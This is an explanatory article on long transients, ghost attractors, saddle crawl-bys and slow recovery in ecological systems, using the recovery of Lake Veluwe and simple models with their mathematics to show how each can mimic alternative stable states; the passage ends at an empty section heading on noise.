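# Long Transients, Ghost Attractors and Slow Recovery That Look Like Alternative Stable States

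## Why a changed system may fail to change back

A long transient is behaviour that looks settled for a long time but is not the system's final behaviour. The idea comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how a system's present state determines its next one. When something pushes a system into a new condition and the system has not come back after the push ends, it may still be returning, too slowly for anyone to have seen it arrive. Observers often conclude instead that it has reached a second stable state and will stay there. That conclusion is open to the same doubt for lakes and fisheries, cities after wars, labour markets after recessions and, more recently, the changes that AI brings about.

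### A lake that stayed murky

Lake Veluwe is a large, shallow lake in the central Netherlands, about 1.5 metres deep on average. Land reclamation created it in 1957, and at first the water was clear, with meadows of stoneworts (algae that grow like underwater plants) on the bottom. Then waste-water plants and farm streams brought in phosphorus, which feeds floating algae. By the early 1970s the stoneworts had gone and cyanobacteria bloomed all year round. In 1979 water managers cut the phosphorus input from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, report that phosphorus and algae in the water promptly fell to about a quarter of their peaks, but the water stayed murky. Stoneworts returned to the shallowest parts around 1990, and the whole lake did not become clear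 until 1996, seventeen years after the cut.

Phosphorus input is the driver here, an outside condition that shapes the system. In a model, it is a parameter, a number that the modeller chooses. An equilibrium is a state in which the system stays unless disturbed. It is stable if small disturbances die away and unstable if they grow. Scheffer (2001), in *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes*, pictures the lake as a marble on a hilly surface, with stable equilibria at the bottoms of the valleys and unstable ones on the hilltops. A storm or a fish kill moves the marble, while a change in the driver reshapes the surface.

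A shallow lake can have two valleys because clear water and murky water each maintain themselves. Plants hold down the mud and shelter the tiny animals that eat algae, and the clear water that results lets more plants grow. Without plants, wind and bottom-feeding fish stir up the mud, and too little light reaches the bottom for plants to return. Scheffer reduces this to one equation:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a - bx + r\,\frac{x^p}{x^p+h^p}$$

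Here *x* is the phosphorus held in floating algae (a rough measure of how murky the water is), *a* is the phosphorus input and *b* is the rate at which phosphorus leaves. The last term is the phosphorus recycled inside the lake, which rises steeply once *x* passes the threshold *h*. Without recycling (*r* = 0), the lake has a single equilibrium at *x* = *a*/*b*. It can have two stable states only if recycling increases faster than losses over some range of *x*.

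With *b*, *r* and *h* set to 1 and *p* set to 8, the lake has only a clear equilibrium when the input *a* is below about 0.39, and only a murky one when it is above about 0.66. Between those values both exist, separated by an unstable equilibrium, and which one the lake occupies depends on its history. This is bistability, and the two conditions are alternative stable states. If *a* rises slowly from zero, the lake stays fairly clear until 0.66, where the clear and unstable equilibria meet and vanish at a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. The murk then climbs from 0.77 to about 1.64. Lowering the input to 0.65 does not clear the lake. The input has to fall below 0.39, where the murky equilibrium disappears at a second fold. This need to turn the driver back further than the point where the shift happened is called hysteresis. Janse, de Senerpont Domis and colleagues analysed a far more detailed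 lake model in *Critical phosphorus loading of different types of shallow lakes*, and they also describe a switch back to clear water that often needs a lower phosphorus input than the switch to murky water did.

In Lake Veluwe, stoneworts disappeared when the water held more than 0.20 milligrams of phosphorus per litre and came back below 0.10. Ibelings and colleagues call this hysteresis, though they concede that field data alone cannot prove alternative stable states. Part of the outward path, as phosphorus rose, is also a reconstruction, because they estimated plant cover in the 1960s from counts of the birds that ate the plants. A lake with only one equilibrium would also leave a gap between its outward and return paths if phosphorus fell faster than the plants could respond, and this rate-dependent loop would look much the same on a graph.

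### Five explanations for not returning

Ibelings and colleagues favour the explanation that the system had a second stable state, in which wind and bream, a bottom-feeding fish, kept enough mud suspended to keep the plants out even at the lower phosphorus level. If they are right, waiting would not have brought the plants back unless a chance disturbance helped. Recovery would otherwise have required cutting phosphorus further or disturbing the system deliberately, for instance by removing fish.

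A long transient needs the same feedbacks, but slightly too weak to keep the lake murky permanently. If the input in the equation is lowered to 0.38, just past the fold, the murky equilibrium no longer exists and the lake must clear. But as *x* falls through 1.2, close to where that equilibrium vanished, it moves at about a thirtieth of its speed at 1.64. Hastings, Abbott and colleagues, in *Transient phenomena in ecology*, call the region around a vanished equilibrium a ghost attractor. The valley has gone, but the slope that replaced it is nearly flat, so the ball hardly rolls.

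A system can also pass slowly near an equilibrium that still exists, if that equilibrium is a saddle, which attracts the system from some directions and repels it in others. For example, a native species that fills its habitat without competitors recovers when its numbers are disturbed. If a few individuals of a stronger invader arrive, the system leaves that equilibrium permanently, but slowly at first because the invaders are few, and this slow passage is called a crawl-by. Hastings and colleagues point out that crawl-bys can recur indefinitely, as in some predator-prey cycles that pass close to a saddle on every round, whereas a system passes a ghost only once. Time delays, random disturbance and a system's spatial extent can also produce long transients. In the fire model of *Spatial modeling of forest-savanna bistability*, the landscape spends long periods mostly under grass, although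 the only steady state of the simpler non-spatial version is mostly ash.

A system may have only one equilibrium and take a long time to reach it. In *Management implications of long transients in ecological systems*, Francis, Abbott and colleagues give the example of marine reserves. After fishing stops, a population needs several generations to approach its new level, which takes decades for fish that mature late. *Established rodent community delays recovery of dominant competitor following experimental disturbance* reports on kangaroo rats recolonising plots 50 metres square. Where other rodents were already established, recolonisation began roughly two years later, and the plots then converged on the same state as the controls.

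The driver may also not have been fully restored. Lake mud absorbs phosphorus when the outside supply is high and, as Scheffer explains, releases it once that supply falls, so phosphorus in the water drops much less than intended. This mattered little in Lake Veluwe, because managers flushed the lake with cleaner water each winter. Nitrogen is a more likely obstacle there. Its concentration stayed above 2 milligrams per litre in most years after the plants began to return, then dropped to around 1.2 in 1996 and 1997, when the stoneworts spread fastest. Ibelings and colleagues think nitrogen may have played a role but could not confirm it.

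Whether phosphorus in the mud belongs to the driver or to the lake depends partly on where one draws the boundary between them. Hastings and colleagues make this point about slow variables, the parts of a system that change much more slowly than the part under observation. The driver is still high if the mud counts as outside the lake, whereas if the mud counts as part of the lake, the driver has returned to its earlier level and the lake is recovering at the pace at which its mud changes. The physical facts and the forecast are the same either way.

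Lastly, the system may have lost something it needs for recovery. In Lake Veluwe, stoneworts had to rebuild a bank of propagules (the spores and fragments from which new growth starts), and zebra mussels, which filter the water, were missing for about two decades. Both returned, but if either had been extinct, no reduction in phosphorus could have restored the old state. This is a stronger kind of irreversibility than hysteresis, where the system can still recover if the driver is reversed far enough.

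These explanations can all be true at once, and Lake Veluwe shows signs of most of them. But the lake is not conclusive evidence by itself, because a commercial fishery removed much of the bream between 1993 and 1998, just as the recovery took hold. Ibelings and colleagues say they cannot be sure whether the lake would have cleared without the fishery.

### What counts as a long transient

Almost any system that is not exactly at its final state is in a transient, so the term needs a narrower definition. Hastings and colleagues require two properties. First, the regime must persist for a long time and attract the system over shorter periods without being truly stable, so that the system eventually makes a clear change to something else. Second, that change must take much less time than the regime lasted.

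*Long transients in ecology* (Morozov, Abbott and colleagues, 2020), a longer treatment by the same ten researchers, also requires every parameter to stay constant, so a shift that follows a gradually changing driver does not count. The system must either stay in an apparently stable regime that ends in a fast transition, or change very slowly, over a time much longer than any of its natural rhythms, until it reaches another regime. A lake that cleared slowly and smoothly with constant parameters would meet this definition but not the 2018 one.

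They also define a transient as "long" only if its lifetime grows without limit as some parameter approaches a critical value or infinity. The time a system spends near a ghost, for example, has no upper bound as the driver approaches the fold. This definition makes "long" something one can calculate, and it explains why a transient may outlast any monitoring programme. However, it describes a family of systems, and a field ecologist has one lake with one history. Nobody can repeat Lake Veluwe's history under slightly different conditions to see whether its murky period would have lasted a century. Calling a particular episode a long transient in this sense therefore requires a model as well as a record.

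The line between a long transient and an ordinary slow return is not very sharp either. Morozov and colleagues show that long transients can occur even in linear systems, where every effect is proportional to its cause and folds are impossible. Hastings (2010), in *Timescales, dynamics, and ecological understanding*, had already listed linear systems with several built-in timescales among the causes of transients. It is probably more useful to distinguish the two by why they are slow. A ghost or a saddle slows the system in one region, and the system speeds up after leaving it. An ordinary slow return has no such region and usually slows further as it nears the end.

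### Mimicry in both directions

A bad state can look permanent while the system is recovering. Francis and colleagues simulated a lake whose phosphorus input had just fallen below the fold. In the simulation, managers inspected the lake every five years and cut the input again if it was still murky. The lake cleared sooner when these further cuts were large, and long waits were fairly common when they were small. A manager who made one modest cut and then watched for decades could see no change and judge the policy a failure, even though the cut had already made the phosphorus input too low to keep the lake murky indefinitely. Real lakes have taken 5 to 30 years to respond to phosphorus cuts.

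The opposite error is to trust a good state that is no longer stable. In another simulation by Francis and colleagues, a native species holds its habitat while an invader keeps arriving in small numbers. The native-only state is a saddle, so the invader will take hold unless somebody keeps intervening, but the early data look like random variation around a stable equilibrium. Removing individuals of both species worked best in the simulation, and adding natives worked much worse than any other strategy. But when the researchers fitted an incorrect model, in which the native-only state is stable, all the strategies looked about equally good. A manager using that model would presumably pick the cheapest, which might well be sowing native seed.

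Hastings and colleagues see the same pattern in about 70 shallow Dutch lakes where a period of low water had let plants spread. When the water rose again, some lakes turned murky at once. Others stayed clear for more than four years, though Hastings and colleagues consider that clear state no longer stable. The review's table lists these episodes as lasting only one to five plant generations, whereas Francis and colleagues define long transients as lasting roughly dozens of generations or more.

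Long transients are hard to distinguish from alternative stable states because the two can occur under similar conditions. DeMalach (2021) notes that long transients can be expected near the edges of the range of conditions in which alternative stable states exist. In the lake equation above, a murky lake stays murky for ever at an input of 0.40 but recovers at 0.38. A measurement of phosphorus input with a 5 per cent error could not distinguish these cases.

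Long transients also make it harder to find the cause of a sudden change, because people look for something that happened just before it. When a long transient ends, the decisive change in conditions may have happened decades earlier or, as Hastings and colleagues stress, may never have happened.

### From final states to transients

Ecological theory has mostly focused on where populations end up, though some ecologists have always dissented. Morozov and colleagues trace the interest in transients back to early work on plant communities that cycle instead of settling, and to G. Evelyn Hutchinson's puzzle about how so many species of plankton share one lake. Modern work begins with *Persistence of transients in spatially structured ecological models* (Hastings and Higgins, 1994), which studied simple models of a single species that alternately reproduces and disperses. When crowding affected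 reproduction strongly enough, the models took thousands of generations to reach their final behaviour, and before then they could switch from apparent chaos to regular cycles or back with no outside cause. Hastings and Higgins concluded that transients might be more relevant to ecology than long-term behaviour.

Hastings (2001), in *Transient dynamics and persistence of ecological systems*, extended the argument to survival. Predators and prey in those models had no stable way of coexisting, but they coexisted long enough to explain what ecologists see. A symposium, *Transient Dynamics and its Implications for Ecological Theory* (2008), criticised ecology courses because much of the theory they taught still dealt only with equilibrium. Meanwhile, researchers on plant communities began to write about "alternative transient states". According to Stanford University's *Transient states*, they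 did so because many real communities are still changing long after their last major disturbance, so a theory about the stable states they might eventually reach does not describe them.

Ecologists had been treating each long transient separately, so that every one looked "novel and idiosyncratic", according to *New in Science* (2018), from the National Institute for Mathematical and Biological Synthesis in Tennessee. To develop a common account of the causes, researchers met there four times between March 2017 and May 2019, as the institute's page *Long Transients and Ecological Forecasting* records. At the first meeting, ten scientists agreed on a list of mechanisms, including ghost attractors, and concluded that a shift caused by a changing environment and a shift caused by a transient call for different management. Their review came out in *Science* in September 2018.

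Hastings (2024), in *Transient dynamics and ecological systems*, finds that most analyses of models and data still concentrate on equilibrium or long-term behaviour. Xu and DeAngelis (2025), in *Mechanisms causing the transition between spatial pattern long transients*, observe that ecologists do not understand well how a long-lived pattern suddenly changes in nature. In their simulations of species that displace one another in a loop, minor local events were enough to trigger the change.

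## The mathematics of slow passage and slow return

A murky lake with a phosphorus input of 0.38, just past the fold in the lake equation, clears slowly. Integrating the equation shows that *x* takes about 22 time units to fall from 1.64 to 0.5, where one unit is the time in which losses alone would remove 63 per cent of the phosphorus. The lake spends 14 of those units between 1.3 and 1.1. Without recycling, the same fall would take 2.4 units, so the ghost makes the recovery about nine times as long.

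### How long a ghost lasts

Close to an ordinary fold, the motion of almost any system reduces to the same equation, given suitable units:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \mu + x^2$$

Here *x* is the distance from the point where the two equilibria met, and *μ* is how far the driver has gone past the fold. If *μ* is negative, there is a stable equilibrium at −√|*μ*| and an unstable one at +√|*μ*|. If *μ* is positive there is no equilibrium, and *x* keeps rising. It moves most slowly at *x* = 0, where its speed is *μ*. Since a small step *dx* takes a time *dx*/(*μ* + *x*²), the whole passage takes

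$$T = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{dx}{\mu + x^2} = \frac{\pi}{\sqrt{\mu}}$$

The same integral appears in *Ghost Attractor Networks* (2026), which proposes a way to generate sequences of actions with ghosts as the transitions between them. For *μ* = 0.01 the passage takes about 31 time units, and for *μ* = 0.0001 about 314. The infinite limits make little difference, because the stretches beyond −1 and +1 take only about one unit each. Moving from −√*μ* to +√*μ* takes half of the total time. For *μ* = 0.0001, this is 157 units to move from −0.01 to 0.01, which would look like a flat line on most graphs.

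Because of the square root, a ghost lasts ten times as long only if the driver is a hundred times closer to the fold. Long ghosts would therefore be rare if drivers stopped at random levels, but often they don't. For example, managers who cut phosphorus in small steps until a lake starts to clear, as in the simulation by Francis and colleagues, will tend to stop just past the fold, where ghosts last longest.

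Recovery is also slow on the other side of the fold, where the stable equilibrium still exists. A small disturbance there shrinks at a rate of 2√|*μ*|, so at *μ* = −0.0001 it takes 50 time units to fall to 37 per cent of its size. Slowness alone suggests that a fold may be near, but it does not show which side the system is on.

The law also holds in systems much more complicated than a single equation. *Vortex breakdown in a hydro turbine draft tube swirling jet* (2026) reports simulations of the swirling water below a turbine, with the Reynolds number (roughly, the strength of the flow relative to its viscosity) as the driver. At a Reynolds number of 820, just past a fold, the flow stayed on a plateau for about 800 time units even though the steady flow it resembled no longer existed. The time spent near such ghosts grew as 1/√*μ*.

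### The oxygen-plankton model

A ghost can also make a doomed system look healthy. Morozov and colleagues show this in a model of dissolved oxygen *y* and phytoplankton *z* (the drifting algae that produce much of the ocean's oxygen), which researchers developed to study the effects of global warming. With their parameter values, the model is

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = \frac{Az}{y+1} - \frac{yz}{y+1} - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \left(\frac{1.8\,y}{y+0.7} - z\right)z - 0.2\,z$$

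The first equation has terms for oxygen production, consumption by the phytoplankton and other losses. The driver is *A*, the rate of production. When *A* is above about 1.384, the model has two stable states, one with plenty of oxygen and one with neither oxygen nor plankton. Below that value, only the second remains.

Morozov and colleagues set *A* to 1.38, about 0.3 per cent below the fold, and started the oxygen at 0.8. It fell quickly for about 20 time units. From about *t* = 30 to *t* = 300 it stayed within 10 per cent of its ghost value, and then it collapsed to zero. An observer who watched only from *t* = 50 to *t* = 250 would have had little reason to expect the collapse.

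The ghost equation predicts this plateau quite well. Near the fold, the two equations reduce to roughly *ds*/*dt* = −(0.00011 + 0.52*s*²), where *s* is the distance of the oxygen level from its ghost value of 0.227. This gives about 264 time units spent within 10 per cent of the ghost value, compared with roughly 270 in the simulation. The same calculation for *A* = 1.30, which is 6 per cent below the fold, gives fewer than 20 units. A long plateau that only looks stable therefore requires a driver very close to the fold, and the model is not evidence that the real ocean is that close.

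### How long a crawl-by lasts

A saddle slows a system for a different reason. In the direction in which the saddle repels, a small distance grows in proportion to itself, at a rate *λ*. If it starts at *ε*, it is *ε*e^(*λt*) after a time *t*, and it reaches an exit distance *δ* after

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}$$

Suppose an invading plant grows at a rate of 0.5 a year while it is rare. It starts with 0.01 per cent of the habitat, and people notice it when it reaches 10 per cent. The ratio *δ*/*ε* is then 1,000, so the invasion goes unnoticed for 13.8 years, and the plant has less than 1 per cent of the habitat for the first nine. Starting with a thousandth as many plants would only double the wait, to 27.6 years. With the original number of plants, a growth rate of 0.05 would raise the wait to 138 years. Very long crawl-bys therefore come mostly from slow growth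 rather than from small starting populations, and they do not require a driver near a fold.

Kuehn, Zschaler and Gross (2014), in *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks*, argue that saddles should be common in systems with many variables. An equilibrium is stable only if it attracts in every direction. If each of *N* directions attracts with probability *q*, independently of the others, a fraction *q*^*N* of equilibria are stable. With *q* = 0.9 and *N* = 50, about half a per cent are stable and nearly all the rest are saddles. Kuehn and colleagues present this as a first approximation, and it probably overstates how often ecologists encounter saddles, because real communities are not a random sample of possible ones and many unstable ones will already have collapsed.

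There is also the problem that most disturbances push a system a little in every direction, including the one that leads away from the saddle. A system should then start to leave almost at once. Kuehn and colleagues reply that some directions are closed to most disturbances. A drought or a cold winter cannot start an epidemic in a population where nobody carries the disease. Saddles at which a species or a pathogen is absent are therefore the best candidates for long crawl-bys. (With continual random disturbance, the typical stay grows only with the logarithm of how weak the noise is, according to *Tails of exit times from unstable equilibria on the line* (2018).)

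Some systems visit saddles repeatedly. Morozov and colleagues describe a model of three species that displace one another in a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each round passes closer to the saddles, which are the three states with only one species, so each stay is longer than the last by a constant factor. Without noise, the stays would lengthen forever. An observer who saw only one stay would probably mistake it for the final state.

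Arroyo-Esquivel, Hastings and Baskett (2022), in *Characterizing long transients in consumer-resource systems with group defense*, found something similar in a model of a consumer and a resource that is safer in large numbers. Dense kelp, for example, attracts predators of the animals that graze on it. For some parameter values, the resource cycles between abundance and apparent extinction. The apparent extinction lasts because the consumers must starve before the resource can grow back. If their density starts at 10 in the model's units and 90 per cent survive each step, the recovery begins after roughly 22 steps. Arroyo-Esquivel and colleagues suggest that apparent alternative stable states may sometimes be two phases of such a cycle. They add that chance events, which their model leaves out, could turn a near-extinction into a real one.

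Some laboratory evidence supports crawl-bys too. Flour beetle populations often stayed nearly constant for a long time before they began to oscillate, and an accurate model of the beetles has a saddle at the population level where they lingered. But Morozov and colleagues note that the plateau appeared in only some of the experiments, although all began with similar numbers of beetles. They also point out that for any stable equilibrium, one can construct another system in which the same point is a saddle that repels as slowly as one likes. Even a very flat plateau is therefore weak evidence of stability on its own.

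### Slow return to one equilibrium

Many systems are slow without a ghost or a saddle. Near a single stable equilibrium, the remaining gap normally shrinks in proportion to its size, so the share of the gap that has closed after a time *t* is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

If *λ* is 0.02 a year, two thirds of the gap remains after 20 years. Half of the original gap closes in 35 years, and 90 per cent in 115 years. Recovery can be this slow without any driver near a critical level, because trees live for a long time or mud releases its phosphorus slowly.

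Unlike a passage by a ghost or a saddle, a slow return never speeds up, but over a short period the difference can be hard to see. In the example above, the return slows only from 2 to 1.3 per cent of the original gap a year over the first 20 years, so its path is close to a straight line.

A slow return can produce a plateau if the system recovers at two different rates. Suppose 70 per cent of the gap closes at a rate of 1 a year and the other 30 per cent at 0.02 a year. Then 28 per cent of the gap remains after five years and 20 per cent after 20 years. The system has only one equilibrium and no feedback of the kind that produces a fold, but on a graph it would seem to have recovered most of the way and then settled at a new level.

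### A loop without a second state

The simplest system that traces a rate-dependent loop has one equilibrium and follows a driver *u*:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \lambda(u - x)$$

The lake equation without recycling has this form, with *λ* = *b* and *u* = *a*/*b*. If *u* rises at a constant speed *c*, the lag *u* − *x* grows at rate *c* and shrinks at rate *λ*(*u* − *x*), so it settles at *c*/*λ*. When *u* falls at the same speed, *x* settles above *u* by the same amount. Once the lag has settled in each direction, the rising and falling paths are 2*c*/*λ* apart at any given value of *u*.

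If *λ* is 0.2 a year and the driver rises from 0 to 100 over 50 years, then falls at the same rate, the rising and falling paths end up 20 points apart. If each leg takes 500 years, they are 2 points apart. The gap shrinks toward zero as the ramp slows, because the system has only one equilibrium at each level of the driver.

This formula assumes that the ramp lasts much longer than 1/*λ*. If the driver went from 0 to 100 in a single year, *x* would only reach about 9 before the driver turned round, and there would not be time for the full gap to develop. For a driver that swings back and forth as *A* sin *ωt*, the area of the loop is

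$$\frac{\pi A^2\lambda\omega}{\lambda^2+\omega^2}$$

which approaches zero for both very slow and very fast swings and is largest when *ω* = *λ*. *Dynamic hysteresis in an autocatalytic reaction network* (2026) reports a similar peak for a chemical system, apparently where the period of the driver matched the system's own relaxation time. So repeating an experiment at half the speed can make a rate-dependent loop larger, if both runs were too fast for the system to follow.

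Berglund and Gentz (2001), in *The effect of additive noise on dynamical hysteresis*, analysed the equation *dx*/*dt* = *x* − *x*³ + *u*, which has two stable states when the driver *u* is between the folds at −0.385 and 0.385. If the driver swings past both folds, the area of the hysteresis loop approaches 1.5 as the driver slows. If the driver stays between them, the area shrinks to zero in proportion to the driver's speed, even though the second stable state exists the whole time. So if a loop vanishes under slow driving, the driver did not carry the system across a fold, but the system may still have more than one stable state.

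Even a loop with true hysteresis shrinks as the driver slows, because ghosts delay the jumps and a slower driver moves less far during the delay. Suppose the driver passes a fold and keeps moving at a speed *c*, so that *μ* = *ct* after a time *t*. The system breaks away roughly when *t* equals the ghost's lifetime at that point, π/√(*ct*). Solving for *t* gives a delay proportional to *c*^(−1/3), during which the driver overshoots the fold by an amount proportional to *c*^(2/3). Making the ramp a thousand times slower therefore reduces the overshoot only a hundredfold. Berglund and Gentz prove that the extra area of the loop follows the same two-thirds law. *Universal scaling laws for dynamical-thermal hysteresis* (2026) also finds this law, but with an exponent of one third for slow sweeps in which thermal noise matters. Since loops shrink in both cases, telling hysteresis from lag requires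 estimating whether the area is shrinking towards zero or towards some positive value.

### Slow variables, delays, space and chaos

A quantity can stay nearly constant while an unmeasured one changes. Pasion and Magpantay (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Transient Centers in Continuous-Time Systems*, study an epidemic model in which the total population changes slowly and infections are close to zero. The disease-free state eventually becomes unstable, but the outbreak is delayed because infections have become so rare that they need a long time to build up again. One of their upper limits on the waiting time contains the same logarithm as the crawl-by formula, although the full system is not near an equilibrium.

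Such separation of timescales can mislead an observer. In a model of two competing species described by Morozov and colleagues, one species grows 500 times faster than the other. The fast species seems to be dying out for about the first twenty time units, but it ends up as the only survivor. The length of such a transient is typically inversely proportional to the ratio of the slow rate to the fast one, so making the slow variable ten times slower makes the transient ten times longer.

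Time delays, such as the years between birth and maturity, can have similar effects. In one model of a single species that declines when it becomes too rare, the transient's length was proportional to the delay. *Chaos in time delay systems, an educational review* (2019) describes a system that fluctuates chaotically for a while and then settles into a regular cycle. The state of a system with a delay includes its recent history as well as its present value, so a single variable can have more complicated transients than it could without the delay.

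In a system spread over space, a change may need time to travel. An invasion front moving at a steady speed crosses a habitat in a time equal to the habitat's length divided by that speed. At 1 kilometre a year, it takes 300 years to cross 300 kilometres, and someone at the far end sees no change until it arrives. Morozov and colleagues also describe fronts that leave an unstable plateau behind them. The population at a given place fluctuates, settles down and looks stable until a second, slower boundary arrives and brings chaotic oscillations.

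Chaotic transients can last the longest. They often arise when a change in a parameter opens a narrow escape route from previously permanent chaos. The system stays chaotic until it reaches that route by chance. In some spatial models, the average wait grows exponentially with a power of the system's size. The statistics of the fluctuations in these models stay the same until shortly before the chaos ends, so no trend in the averages warns an observer that the regime is temporary.

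### Why a ghost points to a fold

Phosphorus input is an added term in the lake equation. Any one-variable system with an added driver *u* has the form *dx*/*dt* = *g*(*x*) + *u*. A bottleneck is a place where the speed, *dx*/*dt*, comes close to zero without reaching it. Changing *u* shifts the whole speed curve up or down, so at some other value of *u* the curve just touches zero at the bottleneck, and the system has a fold at that value.

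At an input of 0.38, the lake's slowest speed is about 0.009. Raising the input by the same amount brings back the murky equilibrium alongside the clear one. The same lake thus has both a ghost and hysteresis, at different phosphorus levels. Showing that its long murky period was only a transient therefore does not rule out hysteresis, and gives a reason to expect it at nearby phosphorus levels.

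Managers can therefore rely on waiting at 0.38 only if the input does not drift back past the fold before the lake clears. For a population declining after its stable state has vanished, Morozov and colleagues expect adding animals and restoring the environment together to work better than either alone. Adding animals gives the population more time but cannot bring the stable state back. Restoring the environment brings the state back, but the population may by then be too small to return to it.

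The argument depends on how the driver enters the equation. If it multiplies the speed, as in *dx*/*dt* = *u*(0.01 + *x*²), a smaller *u* makes the passage slower, but no positive *u* creates an equilibrium. The fold may also lie at a level the driver cannot reach, such as a negative phosphorus input. Where the driver adds to the speed, the link between slow passage and a fold is hard to avoid. A plain slow return has no such link, because the line *λ*(*u* − *x*) crosses zero exactly once for every *u*. A crawl-by does not need a fold either, since a saddle can exist over a wide range of driver levels.

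The same connection appears when two systems with folds influence each other. *Local interaction of two systems with saddle-node bifurcations* (2026) followed paths from 22,500 starting points for each set of parameters and measured how long each path took to leave a fixed region. Ghosts appeared near the border between parameter values where some paths never leave and values where all of them do.

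### Ghosts in more than one dimension

In systems with several variables, it is less obvious what counts as a ghost, and researchers have used different definitions. Koch and Nandan (2026), in *Generalized Saddle-Node Ghosts and Their Composite Structures in Dynamical Systems*, propose that a ghost is a point that meets three conditions. Motion there must be slower than anywhere else nearby but must not stop. Every path that enters the surrounding region must eventually leave it. The point must also become a fold equilibrium as the parameters approach some critical values. They remark that most long transients probably meet the first two conditions, so the link to a fold distinguishes ghosts from other long transients.

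They also give each ghost a dimension, which is the number of directions in which the original fold equilibrium attracted on one side and repelled on the other. The ghost in *μ* + *x*² has dimension one, and all paths leave it in the same direction. Paths from a wide area converge on a ghost of dimension two, slow down and then leave in more than one direction. Two systems that look the same during the slow period may therefore end up in different states.

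Searching all possible parameter values for a fold would take too long, so the GhostID algorithm relies on a local clue. In the equation *μ* + *x*², the slope of the speed is 2*x*. It is negative as the system approaches the bottleneck, so nearby paths converge, and positive afterwards, so they spread apart. Near a saddle, the slope in each direction keeps the same sign, and in a plain slow return the slope is always −*λ*. GhostID finds the slowest points on a simulated path, checks that the path moves on from them, and then tests whether the slope in at least one direction changes from negative to positive.

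In a model of corals and seaweed, the algorithm found the known ghost and correctly ignored a slow passage by a saddle in the same run. It also reported no ghosts in a predator-prey model with two crawl-bys or in a nerve-cell model with one fast and one slow variable. However, Koch and Nandan have not proved that every ghost produces the change of sign, and they accept that other mechanisms might also produce it. The delayed outbreaks that Pasion and Magpantay study could be a difficult case, because there the disease-free state also turns from attracting to repelling while infections barely change.

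GhostID found a sequence of ghosts in a simple climate model. The model had two parts, one ten times slower than the other. Each could tip into a new state, and each made the other more likely to tip. With warming just above both thresholds, there were three ghosts, and some paths passed two of them before reaching a stable state. A record of such a path would show two plateaus, each followed by a shift, all under constant warming. Making one part slower changed which ghost came second. The algorithm also found a network of ghosts in a model of 12 interacting genes, each set just short of its own fold. Koch and Nandan concede that real genes are perhaps unlikely to all be so close to a fold.

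In systems with two variables, a ghost can also be found geometrically. Argasinski, Bedi and Broom (2026), in *Nullclines, Subnullclines and the Asymptotic and Transient Attractors in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics*, start from the nullclines, the curves on which one of the two variables momentarily stops changing. Equilibria are the points where the nullclines cross. Past a fold, the nullclines no longer cross but still run close together, and the system moves slowly through the channel between them. Argasinski and colleagues add two curves, called subnullclines, on which the direction of motion is parallel to one of the nullclines. The subnullclines meet where the two nullclines are parallel, which is approximately the narrowest part of the channel, and the slow paths bunch closely around the subnullclines.

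Argasinski and colleagues use the example of a population of animals that either fight over resources or give way. With their parameter values, the fold is at a background death rate of 0.125. At 0.126, some simulated populations seemed to settle down before they declined rapidly. As the death rate approached the fold, the speed at the narrowest point fell almost linearly towards zero. They use the inverse of this speed to measure how long the transient lasts. That overstates how quickly the duration grows, because the slow stretch also gets shorter near the fold. The appendix by Morozov and colleagues allows for both effects. The speed falls in proportion to the width of the channel, and the length of the slow stretch falls in proportion to the square root of the width. The duration therefore grows as the inverse square root of the width, as it does for the simple ghost.

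Both methods need the equations of the system. GhostID also assumes constant or nearly constant parameters and no noise, and it cannot detect the ghosts of cycles or of chaos. One such ghost cycle, in the model of Arroyo-Esquivel and colleagues, took more than 5,000 steps to die away when one parameter was 0.9 per cent below its critical value. To use either method on a real lake, one would first have to fit a model to the lake's history. In the oxygen-plankton model, an error of a few tenths of a per cent in *A* would be enough to put the system on the wrong side of the fold.

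## What noise and short records do to the distinction

Without noise (random disturbance), the model lake stays murky for ever at a phosphorus input of 0.40 and clears in about 22 time units at 0.38. But real lakes have storms, cold winters and fish kills, which can push a lake out of a stable state or speed it past a ghost. This noise makes the contrast between the two inputs much less sharp.

### Escape from a stable state

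For a system with one variable, noise adds a second term to the equation of motion:

$$dx = -U'(x)\,dt + \sigma\,dW$$

*U* is the height of the hilly surface on which Scheffer's marble rolls, so the first term is the ordinary downhill motion. *dW* stands for a rapid series of small, independent pushes, and *σ* is their strength. To leave a valley at *x* = *a*, the marble has to cross a hilltop at *x* = *b*, which is higher by Δ*U*. The escape time is the average time this takes. If the barrier is high compared with the noise, a formula named after the physicist Hendrik Kramers gives

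$$T \approx \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{U''(a)\,|U''(b)|}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{2\Delta U}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The first factor depends on how sharply the valley and the hilltop curve, and it usually matters much less than the second. Raising the exponent from 4 to 8 lengthens the stay about 55-fold. A 29 per cent reduction in the noise is enough to do this, because the formula contains the square of *σ*.

At an input of 0.40, the barrier that keeps the lake murky is about 0.001 high. If *σ* is 0.02, the murk varies by about 2 per cent around its mean, and the lake takes roughly 3,000 time units on average to clear. If *σ* is 0.03, the average falls to roughly 200. At an input of 0.50, the barrier is about 32 times as high, and neither level of noise would clear the lake in any realistic time. So two lakes can both be in a stable murky state even though one will probably clear by itself and the other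 will not.

Most models with two or more species have no surface *U*, because their populations also tend to cycle. In *Mapping the distinct origins of bimodality in a classic model*, Abbott and Dakos (2020) instead use a quasi-potential, a computed surface that plays the same role. The escape time depends on its height differences through the same exponential, although the approximation gets worse as the noise grows. The formula also assumes that successive pushes are independent. But deviations in temperature, rainfall and river flow persist, as Hastings, Abbott and colleagues (2021) point out in *Effects of stochasticity on the length and behaviour of ecological transients*. Extreme events therefore cluster, and a model with independent pushes may give the wrong escape rate.

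Individual escape times vary widely around the average, *T*. They typically follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of no escape during a time *t* is e^(−*t*/*T*). If the average is 10 years, about 5 per cent of 30-year records will contain no escape. With this distribution, the chance of escape does not depend on the time already elapsed, so a lake that can clear only through noise is no closer to clearing after 30 years than it was at the start. A lake passing a ghost does get closer to clearing, but it changes so little near the ghost that random variation can hide the progress.

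### A fold blurred by noise

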